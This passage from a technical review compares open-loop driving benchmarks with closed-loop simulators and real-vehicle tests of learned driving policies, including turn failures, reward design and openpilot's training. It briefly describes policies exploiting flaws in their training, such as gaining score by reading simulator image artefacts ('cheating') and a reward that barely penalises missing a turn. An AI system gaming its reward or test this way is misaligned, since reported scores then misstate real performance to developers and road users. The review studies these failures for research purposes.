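| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

All four learned from recorded drives. DrivoR also learned to predict rule-based scores for its plans, and AutoVLA was trained further by reinforcement learning, with such scores as its reward.

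The four policies rank in exactly the reverse order on AlpaSim from their order on NAVSIM, but in nearly the same order on HUGSIM as on NAVSIM. Garage's developers report results on AlpaSim, and those of WA-JEPA and DrivoR report on HUGSIM, so they may have chosen versions that did well there. Across all the policies whose developers report results on one of the simulators, the average pass rate was 64% on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Because the HUGSIM turns come from only 22 places, most differences between policies on those turns are too small to distinguish from chance.

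Only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle, while 38 to 48% ended with the car off the road. WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage completed 87 to 91% of straight stretches of similar length on Odyssey.

NAVSIM does not detect this weakness, partly because about half of its turn samples begin with the car already turning, and almost every plan continues the turn. Even at the start of a turn, going straight seldom takes the car off the road within four seconds. In one sample, where the human turned 50 degrees to the right, a version of garage without route information planned to go almost straight and scored 0.95. The version with a route turned right and scored 0.98.

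WA-JEPA had hardly learned to use its turn command. When Gao and colleagues changed the command to "straight" in 300 NAVSIM turn samples, the policy still followed the recorded turn in 279 of them, because the images already showed where the driver was going. In closed loop, the images contain no such clue as the car approaches a crossroads, and WA-JEPA went the wrong way in 42% of the AlpaSim turns.

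Overall closed-loop scores can also hide differences in how well policies handle turns. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, although one passes 68% of its turns and the other 51%. That score mostly reflects how a policy reacts to cars that the simulator adds to the scene. A replay of the human drive scores 0.88 in scenes without added cars and 0.15 in scenes with them.

### What a few degrees of heading error do

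Once a policy drives for itself, it reaches positions the human driver never occupied. Inside AlpaSim junctions, garage's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2 to 3% of frames at the recorded positions, and on 12% of frames when garage was driving.

To find where turns go wrong, Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starting positions. Most policies passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41% of the turns. The policies corrected most of the initial differences before the junction, so the approach gave little sign of which drives would fail. The drives diverged inside the junction, and five metres past the entry, the failing car had the larger heading error in 82% of the comparisons with passing drives.

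The researchers then chose turns that a policy normally completes successfully and rotated or shifted the car at the junction entry. They tested three policies, including their own retrained version of the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

| Change at the junction entry | garage: failed | Retrained openpilot: failed | WA-JEPA: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
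| Rotated 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A heading error of 4 degrees, if uncorrected, moves a car 0.7 m sideways over the next 10 m, which is most of the 0.85 m margin in the lane-keeping example. The policies still recovered in most cases, and the dangerous direction of error depended on the policy.

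In the reverse experiment, the researchers took 71 failed turns and rotated every plan to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human path. These rotations, typically 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey, rescued 36 of the turns. Rotations of the same size in random directions rescued only three, so the direction of the correction mattered. Correcting the car's sideways position as well rescued no additional turns.

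Together, the two experiments show that a small heading error can cause a failure and that many failing policies correct such errors too little, but not why they do so. The correction used in the experiments needs the human path, which no policy has on the road, so it can help diagnose failures but can't prevent them there. Turn scores also depend on the controller that turns the policy's plans into steering. Replacing Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's made the retrained openpilot model fail 6 of 12 turns that it had previously driven without incident.

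### Training a lane-keeping model to turn

In *BridgeSim*, a version of the openpilot model had the highest driving score of eleven released policies over eight-second drives, at 64.8. The model was not designed for turns at junctions. In *LaWanle*, a newer version, before any retraining, passed 19% of these turns on AlpaSim, 11% on Odyssey and 3% on HUGSIM.

Gao and colleagues left its image processing unchanged and trained the remaining 5% of its parameters in two stages. The offline stage used human drives and raised the AlpaSim pass rate to 51%. The closed-loop stage used DAgger and raised it to 76%. In this stage, the policy drove through AlpaSim training scenes, and a program with access to the map labelled each position it reached with a path back to its lane. On the two simulators not used for closed-loop training, Odyssey and HUGSIM, the final pass rates were 56% and 47%.

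Training on the policy's own mistakes accounts for part of the gain. Without it, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points on each simulator. Removing the researchers' hand-written rules for choosing the speed lowered the overall AlpaSim score but made no clear difference to the turns.

The retrained policy passed more turns than any released policy on AlpaSim and Odyssey, but its NAVSIM results did not predict this. Its NAVSIM score is 88.7, and it succeeded on 84% of the turn samples, fewer than any of the four released policies. Much of its lead on Odyssey comes from reaching junctions that the others never reached. On the 46 turns that every policy reached, it passed 47% and came fifth. Some of its training data also came from the same drives as 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes, although the researchers found no measurable advantage there.

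Because the policy was failing after small errors at junctions, the researchers pushed the car off its line in training scenes and taught the policy to return. The retrained policy recovered in 23 of 27 AlpaSim turns with an artificial push, compared with 14 for a control that trained for the same time without the new data. But on ordinary turns it did no better than the control on any simulator, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 points lower.

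The policy had learned to rely on the route drawn on its map. When the researchers moved that route sideways, the policy's plan moved 38% as far, twice as much as the control's. The routes used for training in AlpaSim were accurate, but Odyssey's routes often lie outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had driven without incident before this training, it now completed 2 with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one.

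Training with deliberately inaccurate routes reduced this reliance. Two versions passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the networks they started from. But a control trained for equally long without new data improved by 5 points, and none of the new versions was clearly better than it. Scores on a test built around one diagnosed error can thus improve without better driving, and even a real improvement may come from more training alone.

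### Benchmark scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise a benchmark score directly by using it as the reward. Yang and colleagues call this common practice and list both versions of NAVSIM's score among the rewards used. In one popular method, the policy generates several plans for the same recorded moment, the benchmark's formula scores each one, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely.

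Unlike reinforcement learning in a driving simulator, this method gives the policy one score for a four-second plan, then takes the next training example from another recorded moment. The policy learns nothing about the position its plan would have led to, so the method lacks the main advantage of on-policy training.

Gaps in the formula also affect training. Suppose a policy proposes three plans at the right turn described above: one turns and scores 0.98, one goes straight and scores 0.95, and one leaves the road and scores 0. The average is 0.64, so the advantages are +0.34, +0.31 and −0.64. Training strongly discourages leaving the road, but it encourages missing the turn almost as much as taking it.

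The most direct evidence that benchmark gains do not always carry over to closed-loop driving comes from comparing DiffusionDrive, a policy trained by imitation, with DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning on open-loop rewards. Zhao and colleagues report that DiffusionDriveV2 scored higher on NAVSIM but lower in their closed-loop simulator. With traffic that reacts, it scored 31.9, compared with 45.3 for DiffusionDrive. It also scored lower with replayed traffic and with cars that tried to cause collisions.

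Most of the drop in score came from reduced progress along the route. With reactive traffic, the average share of the route completed fell from 60% to 46%, while the collision component fell only from 95.4 to 94.6. The result is therefore stronger evidence of less capable driving than of more frequent crashes.

The comparison involves only one pair of networks, and *BridgeSim* replaces real camera images with computer graphics, which may have affected the second version more. Zhao and colleagues also tested both networks with a correction for the unfamiliar images and a new rule for choosing between candidate plans. These changes raised both scores, but the reinforcement-trained version still scored lower, at 54.0 compared with 62.7.

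AutoVLA's results in *LaWanle* fit the same pattern. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning on rule-based scores and scored 89.2 on NAVSIM, but it passed only 13% of Odyssey's turns and 67% of its straight stretches. *LaWanle* did not test the policy as it was before that training, so the results cannot show whether the reward helped or harmed it. The evidence of harm is clearer in Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA experiments, where a reward copied from nuPlan's score made the driving worse.

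A benchmark score can also mislead developers who use it only to choose between finished networks. One of the two openpilot versions trained with inaccurate routes had a pass rate on Odyssey turns 8 points higher than that of the networks it came from, but its NAVSIM score was 0.35 lower. A developer selecting by NAVSIM score would have kept the older networks.

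## The same policies tested in simulation and on physical vehicles

Almost all the closed-loop results so far came from simulators. In a paired test, researchers run the same policy in simulation and on a physical vehicle, then compare the results. Few such tests exist, and several of the most detailed date from 2019 to 2022, so they used networks and simulators that developers have since replaced. In both the older tests and those from 2025 and 2026, policies that looked about equally good in simulation sometimes drove very differently on a physical vehicle.

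### Where the simulator and the road differ

A simulated camera image contains only what somebody has modelled. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) first trained policies in two CARLA towns where all the road markings were double lines. These policies did not respond to single lines in real footage. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had looked at real images, and they solved it by adding maps with single lines.

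Errors in simulated tyre and steering behaviour are harder to correct. Sideways grip depends on the tyres' temperature and pressure, the load on them and the road surface. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues consider it infeasible to model all of these accurately (*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, 2025). The same steering command can therefore turn a loaded car on cold tyres more or less than it turns the simulated car.

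Delay is easy to leave out of a simulator, where the wheels can turn in the same instant as the command. On a real car, the camera has to deliver an image, the computer has to process it and a motor has to move the wheels. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and points 2 degrees away from the lane direction. It moves sideways at

25 × sin 2° ≈ 0.87 m/s.

If the real car reacts 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one, it drifts another 17 cm before any correction begins, which is a fifth of the 0.85 m of spare room in the lane-keeping example. The correction also ends late, so a car turning back at 5 degrees per second turns 1 degree too far before its wheels straighten, and then drifts towards the other side. A policy that never encountered delay in training can weave in this way on the road even if it drove straight in the simulator.

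At 30 km/h, the same heading error and delay add only about 6 cm, and at 15 km/h about 3 cm. The sideways force on the tyres in a given bend falls even faster, with the square of the speed. Much of the gap therefore doesn't show up in slow tests. The published speeds for full-size cars in the tests below are all 40 km/h or less.

Other road users are a further source of error, and possibly the largest, since a self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions when different software drove the surrounding cars. None of the physical tests below measured how real road users differ from simulated ones. Most had no traffic, and in the Volkswagen trial the safety driver was responsible for dealing with traffic.

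### The Volkswagen and deepsense.ai trial

Osiński and colleagues, from Volkswagen, the Polish AI company deepsense.ai and Polish universities, trained their policies with PPO in CARLA, each for roughly 115 days of simulated driving. A policy received a front-camera image of 134 × 84 pixels and a copy in which another network had labelled the road, the road markings and everything else. It also received the car's speed and acceleration and a command such as "turn left". Only the labelling network had learned from real photographs. The policy set the steering ten times a second, while a conventional controller held the speed constant. The policy was rewarded for following a reference path, and a drive ended if the car hit something or strayed more than 5 m from it. The simulated roads had no moving traffic.

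The researchers tested ten versions on nine real routes with a total length of about 2.5 km, at 15 to 30 km/h. About half of the routes had simulated copies among the training maps. The trial comprised more than 400 drives and covered roughly 110 km, with each version driving each route four or five times on average. Every version used the same car and camera.

The main measure was the share of the distance that the car drove without human help. The safety driver was told to take over whenever a situation looked risky, and some interventions were unavoidable because the policies had never encountered traffic. This measure can hide serious failures. On a 280 m route, a car that avoids a crash only because the driver takes over for 10 m still scores 96%.

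Among the versions that drove decently, Osiński and colleagues found a poor correlation between simulated scores and road results. They give no coefficient, and they describe the road results as noisy. Selection may account for part of the weakness. If two scores have a correlation r across all policies, and the spread of the first shrinks to a fraction u when developers discard the bad ones, the correlation among the rest falls to about

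ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.8 and u = 1/3, the correlation falls to 0.41. A simulator that is good at identifying very poor policies can therefore give little help in choosing among decent ones, as developers must late in a project.

The policy trained with the least visual variation learned fastest but drove worst on the road. Standard training used ten weather settings, two levels of image quality, and images with added noise, blur, blanked-out patches or altered brightness. This policy was trained with one weather setting, low image quality and no added distortions. It also did worse in a simulated town and weather that the researchers had kept out of training, so testing in those simulated conditions would have revealed a weakness that the training score did not.

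### Wobbling, randomised physics and a kerb

One version chose among 23 fixed steering angles and did badly on the road, mostly because the car swung severely from side to side. The angles were closely spaced around zero, and during the road tests the car steered by their average, weighted by probability. It could therefore hold a straight line, unlike the simulated robot that had no option to steer straight. But averaging makes the steering command sensitive to small shifts in the probabilities. Moving 5% of the probability from the sharpest left angle to the sharpest right one changes the command by 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees.

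The researchers trained this version further with a penalty on large network weights (L2 regularisation) and with the entropy bonus cut to a tenth. The wobbling almost disappeared, but because they made both changes together, the result does not show which one worked. The weight penalty only slightly improved the version with continuous steering.

Fixed choices sometimes give smoother driving than continuous ones. In another experiment, the policy picked a point up to 5 m away and a conventional controller steered towards it. The version that chose among fixed directions drove better than the one that chose from a continuous range of points, which wobbled strongly even in simulation.

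Two versions trained with randomised physics performed below standard on the real car. For each drive, the simulator set new values for the target speed, the strength and bias of the steering response, the delay, and the noise in the car's own measurements. One version had a memory, which should have let it infer the current values from how the car responded, but it did slightly worse than the one without. Osiński and colleagues suspect that the variations did not match those of the real car, or that the networks overfitted. For all versions, they had already measured the real car's steering delay and maximum steering angle and set CARLA to match, so the extra variation may have had little left to correct.

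One fault carried over from simulation to the real car. The reference path joined checkpoints with straight lines, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that a line crossed the kerb. The policy learned to drive over the kerb in simulation, where nobody noticed, and the real car then did much the same. Close agreement between simulator and road did not prevent this, because the error was in the reward.

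Steering error against recorded human drives tracked the road results better than the simulated scores did. For seven routes, the researchers recorded a human drive and compared each version's steering with the human's, frame by frame. Versions with a lower average error tended to drive further without help, though Osiński and colleagues call the evidence statistically weak. In the earlier CARLA study by Codevilla and colleagues, steering error had predicted driving performance poorly. The Volkswagen recordings tested the policies on real images from the test routes, which CARLA could not supply.

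### A digital twin and a simpler model

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular vehicle. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training on one helps a policy transfer to the physical car. The policy steers an electric test car, the Siemens Simrod, along a set path. It uses precise satellite positioning instead of a camera, so the test involves the car's dynamics but not image interpretation.

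The researchers compared the digital twin, which models the car's motion in 15 degrees of freedom, with a simple model that treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels never slip. They trained two of the three policies first on artificial paths and then on paths recorded from real drives. During training, they randomised the twin's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness.

| Training | Average sideways error in simulation (8 paths) | Average sideways error on the car | Error on the car ÷ error in simulation, by path |
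|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, artificial then recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm (3 paths) | 4.75, 1.55, 2.81 |
| Digital twin, artificial paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm (4 paths) | not published |
| Digital twin, artificial then recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm (4 paths) | 1.60, 1.05, 1.50 |

The policy with the lowest error in simulation came second on the car, behind the policy that had come second in simulation. An easier simulated test does not explain this, because the policy trained on the simple model was also tested on the digital twin. The incorrect ranking came from the detailed simulator itself.

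The averages are hard to compare because they cover different paths. Dividing the errors on the car by the published ratios gives the simulated errors, assuming the ratios follow the order of the three paths that both policies drove on the car. On those paths, the policy from the simple model had an average error of about 19 cm in simulation and 49 cm on the car, while the policy from the twin had about 24 cm and 34 cm, so the order still reverses. One path causes the reversal. On that path, the policy from the simple model had an error of 12 cm in simulation, against 37 cm for the policy from the twin, but on the car they were almost equal at 57 and 59 cm. On the other two paths, the policy from the twin was already slightly better in simulation, and its lead grew on the car.

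Voogd and colleagues conclude that detailed models are needed for good transfer. Training for 100,000 steps took almost 12 hours on the twin, compared with 42 minutes on the simple model. They tested only one policy of each kind, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed to the result. The steering wheel also locked at random in several trials, although the car usually recovered. The tests took place in a closed car park without traffic. Even the best average error, 35 cm, would use up two fifths of the spare room in the lane-keeping example.

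### Leaving tyre behaviour to a conventional controller

Steinecker and colleagues reached a different conclusion about simple models by having the policy control a virtual car instead of the real one. They trained the policy on a bicycle model without wheel slip, then trained a second network to predict the policy's actions over the next four seconds. On the road, the virtual car starts at the real car's position and moves according to the bicycle model, and a conventional controller steers the real car along the virtual car's path. If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for a step, and if the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

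A full-size car drove around a closed 1.9 km course at up to 40 km/h. It deviated from the virtual path by an average of 2.9 cm and a maximum of 18.5 cm, which occurred just after the start. Measured along the path, the difference averaged 6.8 cm and was at most 50 cm.

These figures are not comparable with those from the digital-twin study because they measure how closely the real car followed the virtual one. Steinecker and colleagues deliberately did not analyse how well the policy itself drove. If the virtual car had cut a corner, the real one would have cut it too, and the tracking error would still have been small. The test does show that a planner trained on a crude model can steer a real car smoothly when another controller handles the differences in dynamics, at least in gentle urban driving on a paved surface.

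The method depends on the two cars behaving roughly alike, and Steinecker and colleagues expect it to fail when the tyres slide. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes an example. The simulator modelled the car's motor and tyres but did not reproduce drifting accurately, and the policy trained in it overshot its goal on the real car. After 20 trials of further training on the real car, the policy reached the goal faster and more precisely. Learning from a few real mistakes is practical on a test area, but much less so when the mistakes would injure someone.

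### A 1:16-scale car and its simulated copy

Researchers can deliberately crash small vehicles in tests. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with a simulated copy on an 11 m track. Three network designs were trained by imitation, each once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 real ones, which gave six networks. The track layout, camera settings and training procedure were the same in simulation and on the real track. The comparison therefore shows whether the same design fails under the same conditions in both settings, but not what happens when one trained network is moved from the simulator to the car.

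In normal conditions, all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. Their steering angles had no detectable difference in distribution between simulation and the physical track, but their positions on the track did. The physical car took a more angular line, with more frequent corrections. Comparing only the steering angles would have suggested that the simulator was faithful.

Stocco and colleagues then distorted the camera images during the drive, for example with blur, fog or a change in brightness, at five levels of severity. In a second test, they added a small pattern calculated to push the network to steer one way (an adversarial attack). They ran 642 one-lap tests in total.

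| Result | Distorted images: simulated car | Distorted images: physical car | Adversarial attack: simulated car | Adversarial attack: physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 | 4 | 14 |
| Left the track and returned | 45 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 | 28 | 22 |

With distorted images, the physical car failed in 72% of runs and the simulated car in 69%, but the physical car's failures were more serious. Adversarial attacks worked less well on the physical car, perhaps because noise in the real images disturbed the pattern calculated for the attack. A simulator can therefore underestimate one hazard and overestimate another, and no single correction factor would fix both errors.

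Totals can also hide disagreement between individual tests. Severity matched in 58% of the distorted conditions, was greater on the physical car in 27% and greater in simulation in 15%. The most important cases for assurance are those the simulated car passed. Stocco and colleagues list 86 of these, and the physical car left the track in 25 (29%) of them.

Each network's uncertainty in simulation was a useful warning sign. The researchers measured it from the variation in the network's outputs, as Aich and colleagues later did. They then calculated what would have happened if they had run on the physical car only the tests with above-median uncertainty in simulation. They would have skipped 44 of the 86 physical tests and missed four of the 25 failures. This is a good way to decide what to test first, but in all four missed failures the car left the track and did not return.

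The car's top speed was 1.4 m/s. At that speed, a heading error of 2 degrees and a delay of 0.2 seconds move it 1 cm sideways, on a track 52 cm wide. Tests of a light car at walking pace also provide little evidence about tyre grip or body roll, and because nothing else was on the track, they cannot show how a policy reacts to other road users.

### Domain randomisation on small vehicles

At Volkswagen, randomising the images had helped but randomising the physics had not. In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020), Kalapos, Gór and colleagues randomised both together, along with the road layouts, in a simulation of Duckietown, a miniature town for small two-wheeled robots. They trained one camera-based policy with PPO in the randomised simulator and another in the standard one, using the same reward and type of steering command. They then tested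 each policy on a real track and a matching simulated one.

| Average over six drives | With randomisation | Without randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the road in simulation (60 s maximum) | 60 s | 60 s |
| Distance in simulation | 15.5 m | 15.0 m |
| Time on the real road | 54 s | 45 s |
| Distance on the real road, both lanes | 15.6 m | 11.4 m |
| Distance on the real road, correct lane | 7.0 m | 8.4 m |

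The two policies performed almost equally well in simulation. On the real track, the randomised policy lasted longer and went further, and Kalapos and colleagues describe it as more robust. But it covered only 45% of its distance in the correct lane, compared with 74% for the other policy. It tended to drift into the oncoming lane in sharp bends and then return, while the other policy's mistakes were usually more serious. Leaving the road is worse than drifting into the oncoming lane when the town is empty, but the ranking could be different with oncoming traffic.

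Kalapos and colleagues also compared two rewards, one for distance travelled and one for pointing towards the lane centre. With well-chosen steering commands, both led to similarly good driving in simulation. They tested only policies trained with the second reward on the real track, so the experiment does not show which reward transfers better.

Randomisation makes a policy more cautious, which is easiest to see near the limit of grip. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius R is about √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. A policy that cannot estimate friction has to keep to a speed that is safe at the lowest friction in the randomised range. If that friction is 20% below normal, the highest safe speed is 11% lower.

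*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski et al., 2025) measured this trade-off with a 1:8-scale race car on a 17 m track. A motion-capture system supplied the car's exact position, so the policy did not need a camera. The researchers fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of real driving, then trained policies with different amounts of random variation. With more variation in friction, the real car's lap times rose, but it strayed less far off the track. Varying all the car's parameters was worse on both counts than varying friction alone. The best compromise they found was a small variation in friction, with a standard deviation of 2%, combined with an accurate model.

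In their comparison of control methods, two policies shared the same reward formula, training algorithm, car and track. One policy set the speed of the wheels directly, and the other set how fast that speed should change, which rules out sudden jumps. Both reached about the same reward in simulation, but on the real track the first often crossed the boundary by more than 20 cm and could not complete ten laps without a crash. The second drove 20 laps at an average of 5.8 seconds per lap.

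The policy trained without steering and motor lag steered too late on the real car. Its average lap was 18% slower, but it strayed off the track less than the standard policy did. The standard policy set a faster lap than an expert human driver and a conventional optimising controller, but it strayed off the track 2.6 times as much as the controller, by a measure that combines distance and time.

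### Two rewards on a full-size van

The paired test most relevant to reward design took place in Madison, Wisconsin, in December 2025. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran two policies on an electric Ford van without any training on real roads. The policies had the same network design and learning algorithm but different rewards. One policy, VLM-RL, received part of its reward from a vision-language model, a network that measures how well an image fits a written description. The reward was higher when the scene looked more like "clear road" than like "collision". The other policy, DriveVLM-RL, had a similar reward, but when a detector found a hazard, a larger model also picked a description such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", and driving on then lowered the reward. These models were used only in training, not to control the van.

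Both policies had learned from CARLA's perfect map of the surroundings. On the van, software converts a single camera's image into a rough map in the same format and translates the policy's output into steering and pedal commands. Huang and colleagues prepared the policies for these changes in two stages in CARLA, first with the new controls and then with the rough map.

| | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
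|---|---|---|
| CARLA, perfect map and original controls: routes completed safely | 40% | 57% |
| CARLA, perfect map and original controls: collisions per route | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| CARLA, version for the van: routes completed safely | 20% | 27% |
| CARLA, version for the van: collisions per route | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| CARLA, version for the van: average speed at impact | 5.8 km/h | 1.5 km/h |
| Van: following another car | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
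| Van: passing a parked obstacle | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Van: stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Whether simulation predicted the better policy depends on the measure. DriveVLM-RL did better on success rate and impact speed, but VLM-RL had slightly fewer collisions. No measure in simulation showed a difference as large as the one on the road. In the final CARLA test, the two policies completed 6 and 8 of 30 routes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the real stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 16 of 20 trials with VLM-RL and in 4 with DriveVLM-RL.

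Huang and colleagues attribute the difference on the road to the reward, since everything else in the two systems was the same. That is plausible, but the van ran only one trained network for each reward, and two training runs with the same reward can differ a great deal. It is also unclear what the better policy was reacting to. In CARLA, the pedestrians and vehicles on the rough map overlapped with their true positions by less than 1%. When the researchers replayed recorded images from the van, the policy's desired speed fell only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h near a pedestrian. Safety software capped the van at 15 km/h, so a reduction of that size would not have slowed it, although the researchers note that such a replay only approximates closed-loop driving.

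Success rates were far higher on the road than in CARLA because the road tasks were easier. The van drove short, simple scenarios at one site on one day, while the CARLA routes had dense traffic and traffic lights. Although the same DriveVLM-RL policy could drive a real van using a real camera, it completed at most 10% of its routes in four CARLA towns where it had not trained.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the return that a policy will earn on the road:

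return on the road ≥ return in simulation − C₁ε₁ − C₂ε₂ − C₃δ ÷ (1 − γ)².

ε₁ is the error in interpreting images and ε₂ the error in following commands. δ measures how much the policy's inputs on the road differ from those in the last stage of training, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The C terms are constants. With their discount factor of γ = 0.98, the last term is 2,500 × C₃δ, while the return can never exceed 50 times the highest reward for a single step. If C₃ is about as large as that reward, a difference of δ = 0.02 already makes the guarantee worthless. And even a tight limit would apply to the return, which Knox and colleagues' calculations showed can be high for a car that crashes.

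### Agreement between scenes and agreement between policies

Some recent paired data look much more favourable to simulation. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives by one policy with reconstructions of the same scenes in a simulator built by Nvidia, using 138 events at intersections and 75 on bends. Real and simulated values correlated above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre.

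They use this agreement to get more out of a limited number of road tests. If n scenes have both a real and a simulated result and k more have only a simulated one, the variance of the estimated real average falls to

1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

of what the road tests alone would give, where ρ is the correlation. With n = 138 and k = 781, a correlation of 0.9 removes 69% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.4 removes only 14%. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, where ρ was 0.995, Luo and colleagues calculate that road tests alone would have needed 807 events to be as precise. A high correlation is not guaranteed. For a four-legged robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, they found a correlation of only 0.07 between its errors in simulation and in reality, and adding the simulated runs hardly helped.

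This result does not contradict the Volkswagen trial, because the two correlations measure different things. Luo and colleagues kept the policy the same and varied the scene. A narrow street brings other vehicles close both in simulation and on the road, which produces a high correlation even if the simulated distances are slightly wrong for that policy. Suppose policy B passes every vehicle 20 cm further away than policy A in simulation, but 20 cm closer on the road because it handles delay badly. Each policy's simulated and real distances could correlate perfectly across scenes, but choosing between the policies by simulated distance would still select the wrong one.

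The method also estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues point out that safety may depend on rare bad cases that don't show up in an average. They leave it to future work to extend the method to such cases and to policies that change as developers retrain them.

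## Evidence from deployments on public roads

The physical tests described so far were mostly slow, short and free of traffic. Systems in everyday use meet real drivers over much longer distances, but their road results can rarely be connected to a training method. The open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, from comma.ai, is unusually well documented. It steers customers' cars while the driver supervises.

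### How openpilot learns to keep its lane

openpilot's policy does not learn from a reward. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a form of supervised on-policy correction, similar to DAgger, in a simulator built from recordings. The expert is another network, the plan model, which works out what a human driver would do from each position the policy reaches. Road results for openpilot can therefore show whether practice in simulation carries over to real roads, but not whether a higher reward means safer driving.

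The plan model itself learned from human drives, so on its own it would recover poorly from errors, as imitation-trained models usually do. It therefore also receives one second of the recording from later in the same drive. If the simulated car has drifted half a metre to the left, the later images and positions show where the human driver ended up, and the plan model predicts a path that leads there. Goff and colleagues report that it does not steer back without this future information. The policy never receives the future images and has to learn the same correction from the last two seconds of camera footage.

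A vehicle model converts the policy's commands into movement. It includes delayed steering, wind and other disturbances, so the policy cannot rely on one exact response from the car.

### Image artefacts as a shortcut

The older of comma.ai's two simulators uses reprojection. It estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image, calculates where each point would appear from a slightly different position, and fills in what the original camera could not see. The other cars do not react, and lighting and reflections look wrong, particularly at night. Because the errors grow with distance from the recorded position, comma.ai typically limits the shift to less than 4 m.

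These errors also indicate the correct steering. When the simulated car is left of the recorded path, the rendered image smears in one pattern and the correct action is to steer right. Both are reversed when the car is on the right. A policy can therefore do well in training by responding to the smears and ignoring the lane, which Goff and colleagues call cheating. Real camera images have no such smears, so on the road the same policy could drift without correcting.

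Their remedy is to limit how much information about each image reaches the part of the policy that chooses the steering. One network condenses the images into a set of numbers, and a second network steers using those numbers. During training, the researchers add random noise to the numbers, so that each can carry at most

½ × log₂(1 + S/N) bits,

where S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. At S/N = 3, the limit is one bit per number. The whole set can carry about 700 bits, while an uncompressed colour image of 128 × 256 pixels takes up about 786,000. The first network learns to find lane lines, road edges and other cars, and it stays fixed while the second learns to drive in simulation. With so little capacity, it should pass on the layout of the road and lose faint traces of the rendering. Goff and colleagues do not compare policies trained with and without the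 limit, so the size of its effect is unclear.

The newer simulator is a world model with 500 million parameters, trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings. It generates each image from the preceding images and the car's movement, rather than by stretching a recorded image into a new shape. But when the researchers commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated images showed a smaller shift.

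### Three policies in the same tests

Goff and colleagues trained the steering network in three ways and compared the results.

| | Recordings only | Reprojection simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trajectory error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

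The first row comes from 1,500 recordings held out of training. The other two come from closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a simulator with conventional computer graphics. Each lane-centring test started the car slightly out of position on a straight or a bend, and the policy passed if the car settled where a human driver would. The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest error on recorded drives but failed 19 of the 24 lane-centring tests.

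This is stronger evidence against open-loop scores than a comparison of unrelated systems would be, because the three policies share a design but differ in their training. It also suggests that the two successful policies learned more than a shortcut, since MetaDrive's images do not contain the artefacts of either training simulator. The tests do not cover turns at junctions, which openpilot's model handled badly until the *LaWanle* researchers retrained it.

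### Engagement in customers' cars

Both simulator-trained policies then steered customers' cars. Goff and colleagues collected about two months of data from 500 users, who made roughly 87,000 trips.

| | Reprojection simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of driving time with openpilot engaged | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance with openpilot engaged | 48.1% | 52.5% |

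These figures show that drivers found both policies useful enough to leave on for about half of their distance. The figures don't measure how safely the policies drove, because the driver is there to prevent a crash when the policy makes a mistake. If a policy made a dangerous error once every 100 km, and the driver took over for ten seconds at 90 km/h each time, each takeover would cover 250 m. The share of distance engaged would fall only from 50% to 49.9%. Goff and colleagues chose engagement as their main measure because they expect drivers of such a system to take over regularly.

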